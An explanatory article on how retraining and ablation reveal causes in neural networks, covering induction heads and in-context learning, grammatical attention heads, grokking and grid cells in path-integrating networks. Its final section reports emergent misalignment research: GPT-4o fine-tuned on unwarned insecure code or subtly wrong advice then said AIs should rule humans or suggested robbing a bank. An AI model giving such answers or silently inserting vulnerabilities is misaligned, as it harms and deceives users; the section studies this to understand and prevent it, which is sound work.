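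## Suppressing copying during training: the training cause and the mechanism inside

Aoyama and colleagues' results are relevant to learning from examples in a prompt only if that ability depends on induction heads. The evidence that it does was largely that both appear at about the same point in ordinary training. A more direct test is to train a language model under conditions where induction heads are less useful and see whether it still learns from examples in a prompt.

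### What an induction head does

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*. At each token, an attention head selects earlier tokens and brings information forward from them. An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and now reaches "Mrs" again:

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the information that it followed "Mrs".
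2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs" before and makes "Dursley" more probable as the next word.

Researchers detect induction heads by giving the network a sequence of $s$ random tokens twice in a row. The *prefix-matching score* of a head is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of its attention that goes from the $i$-th token of the second copy to the token that should come next, in the first copy. A head that always attends to the right place scores 100%.

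Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as $L_{50} - L_{500}$, where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token of a text. The difference is large if the network makes good use of the earlier text. It rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer networks showed neither change, as expected if an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

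Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. The proposal extended beyond literal copying to similar heads that might match words by meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found a head that copied random sequences and also matched corresponding words in the English, French and German versions of a sentence.

Their causal evidence came mainly from small networks. When they changed the architecture so that a single head could read a token together with the one before it, one-layer networks showed the jump in in-context learning and deeper networks showed it earlier. Ablating the induction heads of small trained networks sharply reduced $L_{50} - L_{500}$. For large models, they had mostly correlations, and they acknowledged that something else could explain the timing. A network might learn at that point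 to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished two ways of explaining why a warbler flies south in autumn. The *proximate causes* act on the bird at the time, such as shorter days and a drop in temperature. The *ultimate causes* are the reasons warblers evolved to respond to these signals, such as the starvation that insect-eaters would have faced if they stayed for the winter. The two kinds of explanation answer different questions, so a biologist can accept both.

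Evolutionary biology distinguishes a trait's proximal mechanism from its distal cause, and a similar distinction applies to a network's properties. When a language model continues a repeated name, the mechanism may be an induction head, while the distal cause is that natural text contains repetition, so training favours weights that copy. The analogy is loose because natural selection changes populations over generations, while training changes a single network. But unlike most evolutionary biologists, researchers who study networks can repeat the training with one thing changed.

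In this chain, the pressure to copy affects the network's behaviour through induction heads. It is less clear whether these heads also mediate its effect on the network's ability to learn new tasks from examples. They might be a *developmental prerequisite*, a structure that has to form during training before a later ability can develop, even if the finished network no longer uses that structure. Ablating the heads of a finished network cannot test this, because the ability has already developed.

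### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, reduced the pressure to copy with a method they call HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They masked the loss on every token that an induction head could predict, so the network still read these tokens but did not train on predicting them. A token $x_j$ is masked if the pair $(x_{j-1}, x_j)$ has already occurred in the same passage. If $U$ is the set of remaining positions, the loss is

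$$-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

They trained one model with the HAPAX loss and one with the ordinary loss. Both models had 1 billion weights, used the same seed and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens of text, of which HAPAX masked 31.7%. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 attention heads had a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever did, and it developed gradually instead of suddenly.

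Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks where the answer is not a copy of the input, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. A second version of the test therefore excluded examples with the right answer.

| Tasks | Ordinary, answer may appear | HAPAX, answer may appear | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
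|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the answer was excluded, both models began to improve at similar points in training. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the sudden formation of induction heads is less closely tied to non-copying tasks than researchers had thought.

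### Side effects of the masking

To test whether HAPAX reduces copying simply because it trains on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues added a third condition that masked the same number of positions in each passage but chose them at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing random sequences was 93.7% with the ordinary loss, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% with HAPAX. The amount of masking therefore does not explain the drop in copying.

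But the control doesn't reproduce every side effect of HAPAX. With HAPAX, a token counts towards the loss only if it has never followed the preceding token in that passage. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the word after a later "Mrs" can count only if it is not "Dursley". The network can therefore lower its loss by learning to avoid repetition, so HAPAX both removes the pressure to copy and creates a pressure against copying.

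The results fit this. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token to be copied less probable, compared with two in the ordinary model. When the task was to repeat the first of three words, the HAPAX model was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model and 33% expected from picking one of the three at random.

This makes the two overall averages hard to interpret. A model that tends to copy can be right by luck if the answer may appear among the examples, while a model that avoids repetition has an advantage if it can't, because every answer in the prompt is then wrong. Sentiment classification is an extreme case because the only labels are positive and negative, so when the right label is excluded, all five examples have the other one. The HAPAX model got 36.8% right under that condition and the ordinary model got 2.7%. When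 the right label could appear, the HAPAX model got 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%. We can't learn much from either comparison about how well the models judge sentiment.

The word-form tasks are better evidence, because the right answer hardly ever appears among the examples by chance. The HAPAX model got 78.2% of past tenses right, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% of plurals, against 63.9%. Avoiding repetition may have helped a little, but a model can't produce the past tense of a new verb just by not repeating earlier answers.

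Because the loss is averaged over unmasked positions, masking also makes each remaining token count $1/(1-0.317)$, or about 1.46, times as much as in ordinary training. With HAPAX, all of this extra weight goes to tokens that copying cannot predict. The control run with random masking kept the usual mixture of tokens and ended after a quarter of the full training, so it doesn't settle whether HAPAX's extra training on those tokens made up for some harm from having fewer induction heads.

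One way to separate these effects would be to keep just enough of the repeated pairs in the loss that a word's earlier continuation is no more or less likely than usual to follow that word again. Training would then favour neither copying nor avoiding copying.

### Copying was reduced, not abolished

The HAPAX model kept about a third of the ordinary model's copying accuracy, along with one strong induction head and several weaker ones. A network that normally develops twelve strong induction heads might need only one to learn from examples. The experiment shows that a network can do these tasks without most of its copying ability, but not that it could do them without any.

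Some ability to pick words out of the prompt survived almost unchanged. When the models had to select a word from a list of five by whether it named a colour or an animal, HAPAX got 49.2% and the ordinary model 48.4%. HAPAX masks only repeated pairs, so the network could still learn to reuse a single word in a new context.

A further experiment suggests why some prefix matching remained. A record of the previous token also helps with other tasks, such as assembling words from their pieces, so training produces previous-token heads even without pressure to copy. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such a head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads therefore tend towards prefix matching before training.

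A stricter version of HAPAX also masks a token if a similar pair has occurred before, such as one with a slightly different spelling. It masked 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying by 89%. The average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded. This may be because the remaining copying had mattered, or because the model lost more than half of its training signal. Randomly masking 52.5% of the tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Even with the strict version, the model named 29.1% of capital cities correctly, against 29.6% for the ordinary model.

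A defender of Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis could also reply that HAPAX suppresses the wrong kind of head. *Concept heads*, which copy the meaning of a word rather than its exact tokens, developed about as strongly with HAPAX as without it. They resemble the heads that Olsson and colleagues thought might match by meaning. So the experiment is evidence against a broad role for exact copying, but it hardly tests the idea that looser matching underlies in-context learning.

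The main comparison used one seed for each kind of training. The margins of error of about half a point on the overall averages reflect the number of test questions, not the variation between runs, so the difference between 19.5% and 20.6% could easily be due to the seed. Two more pairs of models, trained on other hardware, gave similar results: the HAPAX models had one and two strong induction heads, and the ordinarily trained models had eight and nine. A larger pair, with 2.8 billion weights, averaged 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it when the answer could appear. These runs show that models can learn non-copying tasks with far fewer strong induction heads, but there are too few runs to estimate a small average effect.

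Whether the 2022 hypothesis is right also depends on what counts as in-context learning. By Olsson and colleagues' own measure, HAPAX largely prevented it. In one of the additional pairs, $L_{50}-L_{500}$ in the ordinary model peaked at 0.45 and then stayed around 0.42, while in the HAPAX model it stayed near zero at first and later became negative. But when Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only from tokens that copying cannot predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was apparently an improvement in copying. This supports their explanation of the jump but weakens the inference from it to other kinds of in-context learning.

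### An early structure that did matter

Suppressing an early structure can do lasting harm. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that learn to fill in blanked-out words. Some attention heads in these networks specialize in linking grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective or a verb and its object. These heads formed abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test jumped soon afterwards.

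To see whether the jump depended on the heads, Chen and colleagues added a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between grammatically connected words, and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

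| Attention between connected words | Loss on blanked-out words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The experiment suggests that these networks needed the specialized heads to reach ordinary accuracy within this much training. Chen and colleagues call the heads necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong if it means that networks without them have none. Those networks still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues note that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. Encouraging the heads did not raise accuracy, so they seem to be permissive rather than instructive, like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's car.

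The penalty also changes two things at once. It prevents specialized heads from forming by restricting the flow of information between words such as a verb and its subject, and this restriction alone might make a network worse at grammar. Because the heads were missing during both training and testing, the fall in accuracy does not show whether the network needed them to learn grammar or whether they are part of the mechanism that the finished network uses.

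Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty at different points in training. Discouraging the heads for 3,000 steps did no harm, and the heads formed earlier than usual once the penalty was gone. After much longer suppression, they never formed in the usual abrupt way, even without the penalty. The networks did worst when the penalty was lifted at around 6,000 steps, while an alternative strategy was taking shape. Lifting it later did only limited damage, even though the heads did not recover. So the structure becomes hard to acquire after a certain period, but much of the ability can develop without it.

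### What retraining and ablation can each show

Şahin and colleagues' ordinary and HAPAX models can both turn verbs into the past tense. Comparing them shows that this ability does not require the full pressure to copy during training, but it doesn't show what either model computes when it answers. To find out, Şahin and colleagues ablated heads in the trained models. *Function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that the examples illustrate, mattered more for the non-copying tasks than the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. Function-vector heads also developed under HAPAX training.

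This is good evidence that function-vector heads are part of the proximal mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt had earlier found signs that some heads begin as induction heads and later turn into heads that matter more for in-context learning. But the HAPAX model developed function-vector heads without the usual burst of induction heads, so the burst isn't required, although the model may have needed a few weak induction heads.

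Ablation has the opposite limitation, since it shows how a particular model works but not what every model that can learn from examples must contain. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Removing previous-token heads did less damage to the HAPAX model and still less to the strictly masked one, so training can apparently spread the computation over more components. This is a small example of multiple realization, in which the same property arises from different mechanisms.

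Chen and colleagues also caution that a structure that formed early may become *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, and no longer do anything useful. Removing it can still disrupt the network if other parts have adapted to its presence. Ablating such a structure would show that the finished network is sensitive to its absence, but not that the ability depended on it during training.

Combining the two methods narrows the possibilities. In the table, $M$ is a candidate mechanism.

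| | Ablating $M$ in the ordinary network removes the ability | Ablating $M$ leaves the ability intact |
|---|---|---|
| **The ability does not develop in training without $M$** | The network uses $M$, and this training supplies no substitute | $M$ may have been a developmental prerequisite, or backup components took over |
| **The ability develops in training without $M$** | The ordinary network relies on $M$, but training can build something else | $M$ is a side effect, or one of several redundant mechanisms |

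These interpretations assume that the change in training removed $M$ and had no other relevant effect. Researchers therefore need to check that the mechanism changed and to ablate components in both arms. Ablating the few remaining induction heads at many points during HAPAX training would show whether the model ever relied on them.

The checks matter because training can rebuild what experimenters remove. Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for prefix matching to the loss. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random sequences by attending to a neighbouring position that carried the same information. They also tried resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. With these resets, a model with 160 million weights developed three times as many induction heads as usual. In both cases copying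 still lowered the loss, so the model learned to copy despite the intervention. HAPAX worked better because it changed how much copying lowered the loss, instead of targeting one way of copying.

### "Interventional" instead of "causal"

The difficulty of changing one internal feature at a time has led some researchers to choose a more cautious word for their evidence. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied *grokking*, in which a network gets all its training examples right early on but succeeds on new examples only thousands of steps later. They suspected that the network's internal representations must first become concentrated in a few directions. Their measure is

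$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $d$ is the number of directions and $p_k$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $k$. It is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. In ten small transformers learning a form of addition, $\tilde{H}$ always fell markedly before the networks succeeded on new examples, by about 1,000 steps on average.

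To interfere with this fall, Truong and colleagues blended each example's representation with 10% of another example's during training. The networks then took until step 19,420 on average to succeed on new examples, compared with 14,360 normally, a delay of 5,060 steps. When they also made the overall size of the weights change as it normally would, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so the size of the weights does not explain the delay.

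Truong and colleagues call this evidence "interventional", although earlier versions of their paper said "causal". They changed the term because blending may have had effects they did not measure, for example on the direction of the weight changes or on the learning rule's running averages. One formal statement in the paper still describes the fall in $\tilde{H}$ as the "primary causal driver of generalisation".

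Their caution is justified, but their choice of word does not identify the problem. The experiment is ordinary causal evidence that blending delays success on new examples, but it is uncertain whether the delay comes from keeping $\tilde{H}$ high. Blending in another example also adds noise, which could slow learning by itself. A matched control would add a similar amount of noise while still letting $\tilde{H}$ fall.

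All ten networks trained with blending eventually succeeded on new examples. If blending kept $\tilde{H}$ above the critical level, as Truong and colleagues report, then falling below that level is not necessary for success in this set-up. If blending only delayed the fall, the results fit their hypothesis. The fall is not sufficient either, because in a simpler type of network $\tilde{H}$ dropped to 0.15 while accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

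## Grid cells in trained networks: does the objective explain the pattern?

Neuroscientists also train networks to find out why brains have the properties they do. They can't rerun the evolution of rats without the need to navigate, but they can train a network to navigate and see what forms inside it. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) describe this strategy in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*. If a network optimized for a task develops a feature that the brain also has, the demands of the task may be why the brain has it. The paper reports successes with vision and hearing. These explanations are ultimate in Mayr's sense, because they concern the pressures that shaped the brain.

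The strategy led to a long dispute over *grid cells*, neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex. As an animal moves around a room, each grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice, in which every point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are grouped into *modules*, and the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings. *Place cells*, in the nearby hippocampus, fire at only one or a few scattered places.

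Many neuroscientists think that grid cells serve *path integration*, tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a lattice would help. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the cell whose lattice lies one step further north should fire next. This rule works everywhere in the room. If each cell fired at several irregular places, the brain would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Place cells with one location each would also allow a simple rule, but the brain would need a cell for every position.

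### Eleven thousand path integrators

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 units to path integrate, which meant turning a simulated animal's speed and direction into its coordinates. They also penalized large weights and high activity. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, although nothing in the input was periodic. In a square arena, these places formed a square lattice, whereas rats' grid cells usually form a hexagonal lattice even in square arenas. Cueva and Wei suggested that grid cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently". Banino and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Nature* that grid-like patterns emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate.

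Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how generally the result held in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track an animal's position in an arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the learning rule, the seed and how the network had to report position. A network passed as a path integrator if its error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to path integrate, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported possible grid cells in under 10% of these.

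This percentage is not the chance that path integration produces grids, because it depends on which settings the researchers included. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, so a broader search would probably have found fewer. The comparison between different forms of output is more informative. Some networks had to report coordinates. Others had many output units, each assigned a location in the arena, and had to reproduce a target activity for each unit that depended on the animal's distance from that location. These targets had one of three shapes:

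- a *Gaussian*, a smooth bump that is highest at the assigned location
- a *difference of Gaussians*, which subtracts a wider bump from a narrower one, so that activity can dip below zero in a ring around the centre
- a *difference of softmaxes*, which does the same after scaling each set of bumps so that it adds up to one across all the output units.

Most networks learned the task regardless of the form of their output. Networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussians never developed grid cells, while those trained on differences of softmaxes often did. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range that looked most favourable for differences of Gaussians, but only one run in 1,086 had better grid scores than the softmax networks. Two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds failed.

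The listed settings do not include a penalty on high activity, which Cueva and Wei used, so the experiment does not explain why the earlier networks formed lattices. But it shows that training a network to path integrate is not enough to produce lattices.

### Why the shape of the targets matters

The mathematics of the targets goes a long way towards explaining these results. Let $d$ be the distance from a unit's assigned location. A difference of Gaussians has the form

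$$p(d) = \alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2},$$

where the subtracted bump is wider, so $\sigma_I > \sigma_E$. Any such shape is a sum of waves across the arena. In two dimensions, the strength of the waves with spatial frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$F(k) = \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

A network with limited capacity reproduces the targets best by learning the strongest waves. For a plain Gaussian, $\alpha_I$ is zero and $F$ is largest at $k=0$, which corresponds to uniform activity. If the two bumps cancel at $k=0$, the strongest waves share one wavelength but can run in any direction. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) argued in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* that requiring activity to be non-negative then favours a hexagonal lattice, the pattern formed by three such waves crossing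 at 60 degrees.

The two bumps cancel only if $\alpha_E\sigma_E^2 = \alpha_I\sigma_I^2$. The difference of softmaxes meets this condition automatically, because each softmax sums to one. Bumps of equal height but different widths don't cancel, because the wider one has more volume. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, several papers reported using bumps of equal height while their code used the difference of softmaxes. Networks trained on the target the papers described did not form grids.

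The formula also accounts for the grids' spacing. The strongest wavelength is proportional to the width of the bumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that wider bumps gave more widely spaced grids. Nearly every network had a single spacing, whereas the brain has several modules with different spacings. Real place cells have firing fields of varying width, and many fire at more than one place. When the researchers built such variety into the targets, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids.

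### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that all this agrees with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should" and do not appear when it predicts they should not.

This defence is serious, because a theory that specifies when a pattern will appear explains more than a report that it appeared once. The failure of plain Gaussian targets counts in the theory's favour. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues name both nonnegative activity and outputs with a surround as essential. A model's need for particular settings isn't a fatal objection either, because the brain could have those settings, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. Nonnegative activity is uncontroversial,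 since neurons can't fire at a negative rate.

The critics answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, where Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) say that their complaint was never about tuning as such. They object that earlier papers gave the credit to path integration when the researchers' choice of targets had produced the grids. They also dispute two specific points in the reply:

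- Sorscher and colleagues had found grids at all target widths from 11 to 13 cm, in networks of 4,096 units. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of that size on widths from 8 to 20 cm and again found that grids were highly sensitive to the width.
- Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which plain Gaussian targets gave lattices. These lattices were square, and they disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout (the random silencing of units during training) or changed the learning rate. The networks could still path integrate.

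In the experiments, the theory's conditions did not guarantee grid cells. Networks trained from some random seeds failed to develop them even with favourable targets, and the ban on negative activity raised scores for square lattices as well as hexagonal ones.

The two sides disagree mainly about why the grid pattern appears, and less about what the networks do. Every network in the large experiment was trained to path integrate, so the task was part of Mackie's causal field, and the comparison could show only that the targets mattered. Testing whether the task matters requires training a network on the same targets without path integration. Sorscher and colleagues had done this themselves with a simple network that only had to reproduce the targets and received no information about movement. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, it could develop grid-like units too.

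### Grids from other objectives

Hexagonal patterns can also arise when the objective is to preserve distances. If $g(x)$ is the list of all the units' activities when the animal is at $x$, such an objective asks that

$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x) - g(x)\rVert \approx s\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert$$

for small steps $\Delta x$, with the same scaling factor $s$ everywhere. Dorrell and Whittington describe experiments by Pettersen and colleagues in which this objective, together with limits on activity, gave hexagonal patterns without path integration. *Hexagons all the way down* calls the connection between grid cells and path integration in the early networks weak. Training isn't even required. Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, obtained regular grids from a model whose connections they had specified themselves.

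Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless conclude that path integration is the key ingredient. They base this on how the cells fit together rather than on the pattern of any one cell. In models without path integration, the hexagonal lattices fall into two groups, rotated about 30 degrees from each other. In a real module, the lattices all point nearly the same way. When researchers train a recurrent network on similar targets and also require it to path integrate, its lattices line up. This is evidence that path integration contributes to alignment, but the architecture often differs too, because many of the models without path integration are statistical decompositions of the targets rather than recurrent networks.

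Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022) obtained several aligned modules in *Actionable Neural Representations* without any place-cell targets. They required that each movement have its own matrix $T$, which updates the activity correctly from every starting position:

$$g(x+\Delta x) = T(\Delta x)\,g(x).$$

Such a code can contain only a limited number of waves, fewer than half the number of neurons. A single wave always dips below zero, so keeping one cell's activity from going negative uses up many of them. Other cells can reuse the same waves by shifting them, so the best solution is a set of shifted copies of one lattice, called a module. Several modules appeared because the objective rewarded separating positions that still had similar codes, and gave little reward for further separating positions that were already distinct.

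Dorrell and Whittington compared four versions of this kind of optimization. The "linear" versions reward separating positions further even if they are already easy to tell apart, while the "nonlinear" ones reward it only where positions are still hard to distinguish. The table shows the best code when neurons are scarce.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
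| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells that fire at several irregular places | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four versions. Path integration is therefore an INUS condition of grid cells in this set-up. It is necessary, but it produces grid cells only when neurons are scarce, and getting several modules, as in the brain, also requires a nonlinear objective.

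### What the objective contributes

Training a network to path integrate is not sufficient to produce grid cells, although "Networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells" suggests that it is. Thousands of trained networks tracked position without developing grid cells.

A more defensible claim is that the objective is sufficient given certain *auxiliary choices*, the settings that the task does not dictate, such as the shape of the targets. But this can be true even if the objective contributes nothing. Salt and a lit match are together enough to light a candle, for example, though the salt is irrelevant. To show that path integration contributes, researchers have to remove the task while keeping the auxiliary choices. The surround in the targets could be enough to produce hexagonal units without the task, but the task does seem to contribute to aligned lattices.

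Whether path integration is necessary also depends on which property is being explained. Hexagonal units in general don't require it, since several objectives produce them, but grid modules do in Dorrell and Whittington's four-way comparison. The claim that a population of cells needs path integration to develop the pattern also differs from the claim that animals need grid cells to path integrate. Experiments testing the second claim disrupt grid cells in mice and find that path integration suffers. After criticism from referees, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated how strong and specific this evidence is.

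### One pattern, several mechanisms or several histories

Grid patterns seem to be another case of multiple realization, in which different mechanisms produce the same result. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, cells tuned to both the lattice and a direction of movement shift the activity across the module as the animal moves. Measured connections between neurons fit this model. But in standard recurrent networks, units that fire in parallel bands seem to do the path integration. Dorrell and Whittington report that these networks can track position without their grid units.

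Multiple realization makes it unsafe to infer a shared mechanism from a shared pattern, but the pattern can still have a shared reason, since people built both kinds of clock to tell the time. If different mechanisms all led to grids under the same task, that would support the task as the explanation. The band units raise a more specific problem, because the proposed reason for grid cells is that they help with path integration, and the grid units in these networks apparently don't, at least once training is over. Dorrell and Whittington attribute the networks' grids to objectives that favour one wavelength and turn the band patterns into a lattice.

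A property can also have *many training routes*, meaning that different objectives or data lead to it, whether or not the resulting mechanism is the same. This undermines the inference from the property back to its cause. Let $G$ be the observation that the brain has grid cells, and let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be two objectives that might have shaped it. Then

$$\frac{P(O_1 \mid G)}{P(O_2 \mid G)} = \frac{P(G \mid O_1)}{P(G \mid O_2)} \times \frac{P(O_1)}{P(O_2)}.$$

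If both objectives produce grids equally often, the first ratio on the right equals one, and finding grids in the brain gives no reason to prefer either objective.

Choices other than the objective affect the same ratio. A referee of Dorrell and Whittington's review argued that modellers had looked for the function of grid cells and the right settings at the same time, which biases them towards settings that produce grids. Dorrell and Whittington disagreed, saying that a theory can be useful even if it is correct only within a certain range of settings. A narrow theory can be true, but if researchers would also have adjusted the settings until grids appeared under a mistaken objective, their success is little evidence for the objective they chose.

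A network that path integrates without grids does not show that path integration is the wrong explanation of grid cells either. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, one objective can have many good solutions, and a network may learn a different one from the brain. The network may lack a constraint that the brain has, such as a shortage of neurons. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the missing requirements may include the ability to represent a very large range of positions and to correct errors.

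Researchers can narrow down the routes by comparing properties that differ between them. A network's overall success at predicting brain recordings may not distinguish them. Nayebi and colleagues found that some path-integrating networks predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a network's score on this test rises with the number of independent patterns in its activity, which would give any network with sufficiently varied activity an advantage.

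More specific features distinguish better between the candidate objectives. Alignment is evidence against the objectives without path integration, and the presence of several modules is evidence against the linear ones. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that the brain's grid cells likely have a different origin from those in trained networks. Cells tuned to both lattice and direction provide a further test. According to Dorrell and Whittington, no network trained to path integrate has yet been reported to use these cells as the brain seems to.

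## Fine-tuning on insecure code: many sufficient causes of one broad change

In *emergent misalignment*, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported this change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in 2026. Like hexagonal patterns, which can come from several objectives, the change has several possible causes.

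### Insecure code, secure code and insecure code for teaching

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability that the assistant didn't warn the user about. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should rule over humans, about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The journal version reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

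Two control arms make the experiment much more informative.

| Arm | Request | Code in the response | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary | Vulnerable | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary | Safe | Almost none |
| Teaching | Asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose | Vulnerable | Almost none |

The secure arm shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the broad change. The teaching arm keeps the code nearly the same but changes the assistant's apparent intent, because giving vulnerable code to someone who asked for it does not betray them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reprints some of the requests. In an ordinary one, the user asks for a form where people can enter a bio, location and website. In the teaching version, the user is "validating a security scanner", with a note that the code intentionally contains vulnerabilities.

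These additions make the intent innocent, but they also make the vulnerable code predictable, and this may be what matters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example during fine-tuning and left it out when testing. The model still wrote insecure code, but its misalignment was almost eliminated, even though the sentence makes the apparent intent worse. If innocent intent were what protects a model, the sentence should have increased misalignment. A placebo sentence in a similar style, which mentioned writing code but no errors, did not help.

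Their explanation is that the sentence makes the bad responses less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model generally. The arithmetic of the loss fits this. If a model gives the next word a probability $p$, the push on that word's score is proportional to

$$1 - p.$$

If a prompt raises the probability $p$ of the word that makes the code insecure from 0.2 to 0.8, the push from training on that word falls to a quarter of its size.

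Tan and colleagues re-examined models from the teaching arm. These models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the ordinary requests, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to cause broad misalignment. But when the researchers added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the test prompt, the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. The teaching arm had therefore acquired some broad misalignment, which did not show up in the usual test because its prompts lacked the context of the training examples.

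### Other training data with the same effect

OpenAI researchers soon found that broad misalignment did not require code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They generated a correct response, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each request. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the wrong responses in any field, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

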